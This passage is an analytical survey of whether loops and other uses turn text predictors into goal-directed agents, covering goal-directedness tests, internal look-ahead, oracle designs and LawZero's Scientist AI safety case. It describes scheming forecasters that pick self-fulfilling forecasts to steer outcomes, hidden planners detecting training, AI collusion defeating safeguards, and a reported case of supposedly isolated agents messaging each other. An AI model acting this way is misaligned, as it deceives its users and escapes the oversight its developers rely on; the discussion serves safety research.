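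The share of the improvement credited to the loop depends on whether the model or the loop is changed first, because the strong model in a loop solved 80 tasks. If it had solved only 35, the loop would have added 5 tasks to either model, and the share would be the same in either order. Statisticians call any departure from this an interaction. Here most of the improvement needs both the strong model and the loop, so it can't be divided into a part due to each.

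In Astra's results, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points in the Standard harness but 0.6 in the adapter. The extra reasoning therefore accounts for about 56% of the 81.1-point gap between the worst and best combinations if the effort is raised first, but less than 1% if the harness is changed first.

(The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Nobody can score above 100%, so a model at 98% has little left to gain from extra effort.)

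A whole system can also do things that don't happen within any single model call. For example, METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages with one another during an evaluation.

### What the scores leave out

All these results measure capability. A system that solves more problems may be better at choosing actions for their consequences, or it may just know more mathematics. None of the experiments varied whether the model had been trained to act. mini-SWE-agent can be so short partly because developers have spent heavily on training models to work as agents.

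The most direct test of the loop argument would compare a base model with its reward-trained version, running each both in a single call and in a loop. If the loop helped both models about equally, the argument would hold for pure predictors much as its defenders say. If it helped only the reward-trained model, premises 2 and 3 would hold only with reward training as well as code. Neither the leaderboards nor the ARC Prize results include this comparison. The closest evidence comes from RAP, a block-stacking planner that used a base model in a very simple world.

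### Measuring effort instead of success

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate goal-directedness from ability. They define it as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

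In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres tall, so a random tower averages 15 centimetres. The model can measure any block any number of times, with an error of about 10% each time. Suppose separate tests show that it estimates heights well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16.5. It has gained 1.5 centimetres over a random tower out of a possible 2, so it scores 75%. A model that measures badly can still score 100% if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

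Most of the eight models tested fell short of 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor tower. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only task, but no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement.

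The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests the score measures something stable. The ranking also mostly matched how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score, but it stayed well below 100%.

The method assumes that short tasks need less motivation than long ones and that a model knows how to combine the short tasks. It also measures only pursuit of the goal given in the prompt. A model may stop taking measurements because its developers trained it to finish quickly, which would be a conflict between goals rather than the lack of one. The models were all commercial assistants from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe pure predictors or current agents.

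Everitt and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a property of models, but a programmer could raise a model's score on their measure without changing the model, by adding code that repeats every measurement five times. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) provides some evidence that changes to the scaffold can matter. Changing the sequence of a model's reasoning, actions and observations improved its results in conversations about prices and donations, though the test measured outcomes, not effort relative to ability.

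Another proposal, the Functional Intentionality Test, grades a system by how firmly it keeps its goal. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the test, a system that only reacts is at level 0, one that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal within a single context is at level 2. Keeping a goal across contexts depends on memory, which in most agents is part of the scaffold.

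### Looking inside an agent in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests of an agent with measurements inside its network. The agent used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it acts. On each turn, the agent received a text map of a maze and chose one step.

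Turning or mirroring the maze made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on habits such as going right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned in training that keys mean progress in games. This looks like a small case of borrowed agency competing with the goal in the prompt.

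They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurred but put the agent and the goal in about the right places. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. A model can therefore look less goal-directed than it is because it pursues the goal using an inaccurate representation of the maze.

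The researchers used another probe to read the agent's plan from the network's activity. After the written reasoning, the probe identified the next step 66% of the time. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five steps right only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the network contains some information about later steps, but not much that a probe can extract. The researchers couldn't show that the model uses this information. Altering the activity in a single layer at the places the probes read from didn't affect the agent's choices, although replacing it in all layers at once affected them at some positions.

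### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best causal evidence of search inside a network's weights comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines the network on its own. The network receives a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in one pass, so no outside code can look ahead for it.

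The researchers chose puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to solve without considering later moves. Such a line might begin with a sacrifice that makes sense only because of the player's next move. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately at first, then passes information between them in its 15 layers. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the activity for one square from the second run into the first. This technique, called activation patching, shows whether the output depends on what the network has stored at that square.

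The copying made little difference at most squares, but it made a large difference at squares where a piece would land later in the best line, even though the network was only choosing the first move. The researchers also found components that carry information from the square where the third move lands back to the square where the first move lands. The third move is the player's next turn, after the opponent's reply, so this mechanism looks ahead one full exchange.

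Look-ahead in the weights doesn't always decide what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets", and argues that the look-ahead still works there but learned preferences override it. Someone who assumed that the look-ahead controls every move would therefore mispredict some of them.

Leela shows that a network can learn to look ahead in a single pass. But it learned chess by playing to win, so it doesn't show that training on text produces this ability. It is at most indirect support for Christiano's third route, in which a predictor develops goal-directed thinking because such thinking helps it predict.

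### Planned rhymes

Text offers a similar test, because a writer who wants to end a couplet well has to choose the last word before the words that lead up to it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model had started the second line, they found features, or patterns of internal activity that stand for particular words, for possible rhymes. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) recounts that they then suppressed the features for the planned word and inserted another word. This changed the ending only when they intervened at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme, and the plan extended to the end of one line.

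*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if something inside it causes a specific later word and also shapes the preceding words to fit that word. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, not "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

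Results from other open models are mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how much better a probe can read the rhyme at the line break than at the first word after it. In Gemma-3 models, the gap grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. A probe shows only that the information is present, but *What's the plan?* (2026) changed the activity at the line break. This changed the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the break after the first line, but not after the second, where no rhyme is due.

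*Planning or Improvisation?* looked for the same effect in open models and didn't find it. Its method starts from features that produce a rhyming word, so it would miss a plan stored in any other form. I take this as a reason to doubt that all models plan rhymes at the line break, but not as evidence against the positive results.

Training a model purely to predict text favors this skill, because human poets plan their rhymes and a model that anticipates the rhyme predicts the rest of the line better. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through later training, so that experiment can't show which stage taught it to plan. Planning a rhyme concerns the model's own next few words, whereas the restaurant loop has to plan for a website that may show no free tables. None of the rhyme experiments tests whether a model chooses its words for their effect on anything outside the text.

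## Using a predictor without building an agent

If a loop can turn a predictor into an agent, other ways of using its answers might do so too. Some people go further than the three conclusions at the start and hold that a predictor becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its answers. If they are right, a predictor is safe only if nobody acts on its answers.

### An argument about advice

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, and his colleagues proposed an AI that would explain the world without acting in it. A post about their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, started an argument on the forum LessWrong. One commenter wrote that if people do the experiments such a system suggests, or "act on any advice it gives in any way, then it's an agent".

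A reply said that whether a model is an agent depends on how people train it, not how they use it. A later comment suggested that a model might not be an agent by itself, but the model plus a particular way of using it might be.

The most detailed reply granted that people can turn an oracle into an agent, but denied that every use does. Powerful agents are worrying because they produce whatever outputs will bring about a certain outcome, even if people try to prevent it, so those outputs have to change when people plan to respond differently. An oracle's answers depend only on a standard such as truth, so they stay the same however people plan to respond.

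Suppose the organizer of a village fair asks for the chance of rain on Saturday, and the best estimate is 30%. An oracle answers 30%, whereas a scheming system gives whatever figure will make the fair go ahead.

| Organizer's rule | Oracle's answer | Result | Scheming system's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel if the chance is above 50% | 30% | Fair | 30% | Fair |
| Cancel if the chance is above 20% | 30% | No fair | 10% | Fair |
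| Assume the forecast is wrong, and cancel if it is below 50% | 30% | No fair | 90% | Fair |

When the organizer's rule changes, the oracle still gives the same answer, and the result changes. The scheming system instead changes its answer, which keeps the result the same, as we would expect from a goal-directed optimizer. Both systems give the same answer in the first row, so a single answer can't show which kind of system produced it. A tester would have to change the organizer's rule and see whether the answer changes, much as Kenton and colleagues changed the ice under the mouse.

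The organizer and the oracle together do pursue a goal, as the first commenter says, but the goal is the organizer's. The oracle would give the same figure to a rival who hoped the fair would be cancelled. The independence argument also assumes that somebody has built such an oracle, which is a separate problem.

### Where independence fails

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning, while a classifier that only learns accurate probabilities is not. A critic quoted this passage in the comments on the paper and objected that a classifier could rate chess moves by quality, and would then become a player as soon as someone called its outputs "moves".

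The independence test distinguishes the classifier from a system that chooses its ratings in order to win. If someone connects the classifier to a board that always plays the lowest-rated move, its ratings stay the same and it loses, while the other system would reverse its ratings. But anyone who plays the classifier's top-rated moves still gets a strong chess player, because rating a move as "best" already means rating it by how much it helps to win.

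Requests for plans have the same problem. Another commenter imagined asking an oracle what code to put into a robot, then installing it. An honest answer to "Which program would make this robot collect the most litter?" is a program selected for its consequences. That program could be a powerful agent, and it may contain a loop that reacts when people get in the robot's way.

Independence also fails when an answer affects whether it is true, a case the detailed reply set aside. In the earlier bank example, a forecast of either 10% or 99% would have been accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one an oracle gives.

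A loop that chooses messages by their predicted effects can produce a misleading forecast even when the predictor is accurate. Suppose a program considers ten possible rain forecasts, from 5% to 95%, and asks the predictor how likely a fair is to go ahead if the organizer receives each one. The program then sends the organizer the forecast that makes the fair most likely to go ahead. If the organizer cancels whenever the forecast is above 20%, the program will send 5% or 15%, regardless of the actual chance of rain.

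Affecting the world in a consistent way doesn't seem to be enough to turn an oracle into an agent like this, though one commenter thought it was, even without feedback, and that people could easily build such an agent by accident. A billboard that displays every rain forecast influences how people dress, but nothing chooses the forecasts for that influence. If the billboard's owner tried several forecasting systems and kept the one that sold the most umbrellas, the forecasts would be chosen for their influence.

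### Training for outcomes

Another comment in the thread ranked training methods by how likely they are to produce a dangerous agent. The risk is highest for a system that takes many actions per second for years and learns from a company's share price. Reward training for language models is several steps lower, because the tasks are shorter and less closely connected to the world. The risk is lowest for training that scores a system's outputs directly, without regard to what they cause.

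This ranking seems reasonable for a fixed amount of training. But one commenter pointed out that developers usually want a particular ability, such as curing cancer. If agency helps with that, a system without it may need far more computation to reach the same ability, and the extra computation could make an agent more likely to develop by accident. As an extreme case, the commenter imagined picking a network's weights at random until the network happened to predict well. This method rewards nothing, yet few people would consider the result safer. Nobody in the thread could say which effect is larger.

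### What Scientist AI predicts

Bengio leads work on his proposal, Scientist AI, at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. In July 2026, LawZero announced a formal safety case for it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The safety case is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which describes a central component called the Predictor. Given a statement and some context, the Predictor returns the probability that the statement is true.

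Unlike a language model, which learns to continue text, the Predictor learns to explain it. Before training, software rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. If a newspaper prints "The bridge is safe", the data record that the newspaper printed this on a certain date. Only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter the data as facts. Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that could explain the record. These must include "The bridge is safe", and the Predictor estimates how likely it is to be true.

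For example, suppose ten websites make the same claim, which had an even chance of being true beforehand. A language model would probably repeat it too. The Predictor should take into account where the websites got it. If each website checked the claim independently and such checks are right 60% of the time, the claim is about 98% likely to be true. If nine of the websites copied the tenth, it is only 60% likely.

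This design is meant to remove two sources of goals. The Predictor treats text about people's aims as evidence about those people, so it should acquire less agency from them than a base model does. Developers also never reward it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people gives the assistants a stake in the consequences of their outputs. LawZero plans to train the Predictor on a fixed dataset instead. Developers may add later events to a future Predictor's training data, but they may not choose between Predictors based on what happened after people used them.

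*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) summarizes the approach for general readers. It describes agency as depending on affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while increasing the third. For creative work, it proposes adding a generator and having a neutral estimator check the generator's ideas. LawZero has also studied whether a model could use dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, to detect that it is in training. A hidden planner would need to detect this.

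### No preference between futures

Bengio and colleagues give a formal condition, consequence-invariance, that resembles the independence argument. If two futures are equally likely given everything known about the past, swapping them should not change the Predictor's answers.

In one example, a marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. People publish the Predictor's forecast of the next move, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A scheming forecaster could therefore steer the marker towards +5 by forecasting a 75% chance of "right" whenever it is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

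A consequence-invariant Predictor can't pull the marker towards +5 from both sides. Left and right are mirror images here, so its forecast of "right" at −3 must equal its forecast of "left" at +3. The scheming forecaster gives 75% for "right" at −3 but only 25% for "left" at +3. To satisfy the condition, a forecaster that pulls the marker towards +5 from −3 would have to pull it equally towards −5 from +3.

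The condition still allows a forecaster to steer the marker back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It also protects people only where the world contains such symmetries and the Predictor can express them in its statements. A bank run, for example, is not the mirror image of a calm month. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how common these symmetries are. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, they have the scaffold choose among them by explicit rules that people can check, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. The system still chooses a forecast for its consequences, but it does so openly and outside the Predictor.

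Bengio and colleagues require the training process to satisfy consequence-invariance, because a partly trained Predictor will make uneven mistakes. They then prove that

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones that score about equally well on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

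The difficulty is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but don't measure either. They consider only harms that require many coordinated mistakes, such as repeatedly judging dangerous answers to be safe. Random mistakes should rarely form such patterns, and training doesn't reward them. The argument is weaker if a single flaw can cause all the mistakes, as a planner hidden in the weights could. Bengio and colleagues reply that the planner would have to appear in the Explainer's written explanations or keep making errors that training penalizes. They concede that some of a network's beliefs might never appear in words.

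No one has yet shown that the whole system can be built. The safety case lists what the rewriting software must do but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It also leaves open whether the Predictor's sense of "true" will stay accurate on subjects where the data contain few facts and many claims.

### If someone adds the loop anyway

The original proposal acknowledges that a loop could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The post on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a feedback loop like the one in the restaurant example. It adds that a malicious user who built such a loop without safeguards could cause a loss of human control, and that preventing this would take technical guardrails, security measures and laws.

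The 2026 paper puts its guardrail in the scaffold. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the code withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues also want any agency the system needs to come from scaffold code that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking the code's actions.

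The proof doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor or people who misuse it. A guardrail also works only if people keep it, and someone who steals the weights can delete it and write the restaurant loop instead.

### An earlier proposal

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) looks for ways to use a powerful predictor without having it plan. It treats a language model as if it predicted what a camera would record, where the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. The prompt stands for something the camera has already recorded, and the model predicts what else it would record. A user could, for instance, describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the paper that appears a year later.

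They contrast this with using the predictor to choose actions directly. A program that picked whatever action led to the most happy people on camera might choose one that only made people look happy. But a prompt also describes only what the camera records. A user can specify a news report of a cure for cancer but not the cure itself, and the report could be false.

Avoiding an explicit search provides limited safety, because a prompt can select as strongly as a loop that retries until a verifier accepts. Suppose a successful-looking paper would follow the prompt once in a million samples. Asking the model to assume that the paper exists amounts to sampling until one appears, with a verifier that checks only what the camera records.

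The model can also explain an observation in a way the user didn't intend. Hubinger's example is a prompt stating that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that had learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. More seriously, a prompt for an unusually brilliant paper might lead the model to predict the work of a future AI, possibly one with harmful aims. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing prompts that make a human author more likely. They considered careful prompting the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from such models, despite problems they called potentially fatal.

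Their proposal also assumes a myopic model, which makes each prediction as accurate as possible, even when a less accurate one would make later predictions easier. They were unsure whether models still fit this description after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is now routine.

Later work has found further problems, including the two failures Douglas and colleagues described in predictors that copy experts. Bengio's 2025 proposal also used hypothetical questions, asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no influence. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this safeguard fails if AI systems collude. A forecast that assumes the AI has no influence may also be wrong about the real world, where people read the forecast and react. The 2026 safety case instead has the Predictor forecast what will happen if people receive a given answer. The safety case is also an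 attempt to solve the camera problem, because the Predictor estimates whether a cure works rather than whether a report of a cure will appear.

### Four ways to use a predictor

People can use the same predictor to answer a question about the weather or to run an advertising campaign. The table compares four uses by how much each involves selecting outputs for their consequences.

| Use | Example | Selection for consequences | If people get in the way |
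|---|---|---|---|
| One factual answer | The chance of rain on Saturday | None, unless the answer affects its own truth | The answer stays the same |
| One plan, reviewed by a person | A plan to attract 500 visitors to the fair | Whatever the question demands, plus the reviewer's decision | The plan stays the same, apart from any steps that allow for this |
| Many plans, ranked by forecast results | The best of 1,000 such plans | Can make a particular plan up to 1,000 times as likely | The ranking changes if the forecasts include it |
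| Automatic execution with feedback | Software that buys advertisements, watches ticket sales and adjusts | Can build up with every step | The next action changes |

The amount of selection in the second row varies widely. A base model asked for a plan gives a typical one, which involves little selection. An oracle asked for the best possible plan has to select it from all the alternatives, so its single answer can involve more selection than ranking a thousand ordinary plans.

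Hardly anyone disputes the last row. Even the commenter who defended oracles agreed that a scaffold with feedback can in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as reinforcement learning over long periods can. The commenter who called any useful oracle an agent objects even to the first row, but the fair example counts against that view. Competitive pressure may push people toward the setups lower in the table, but some setups are still more dangerous than others.

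The hardest disagreement is over the second row. The defender of oracles found plans much less worrying than feedback loops and offered to explain why separately, and the other person in the exchange thought this plausible but not certain. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to find sufficiently powerful plans is dangerous even if it only displays them. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to stay in the second row by asking for research that people could read, and to avoid the direct planning in the third. Bengio and colleagues would allow later uses behind a guardrail, but their proof doesn't cover those uses.

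How much a review helps depends largely on whether the reviewer can understand the plan. The organizer of the fair can read a two-page plan in ten minutes and cross out anything that looks wrong. The robot's program belongs in the same row, but if it had a million lines, a person could approve it without knowing what the robot would do.
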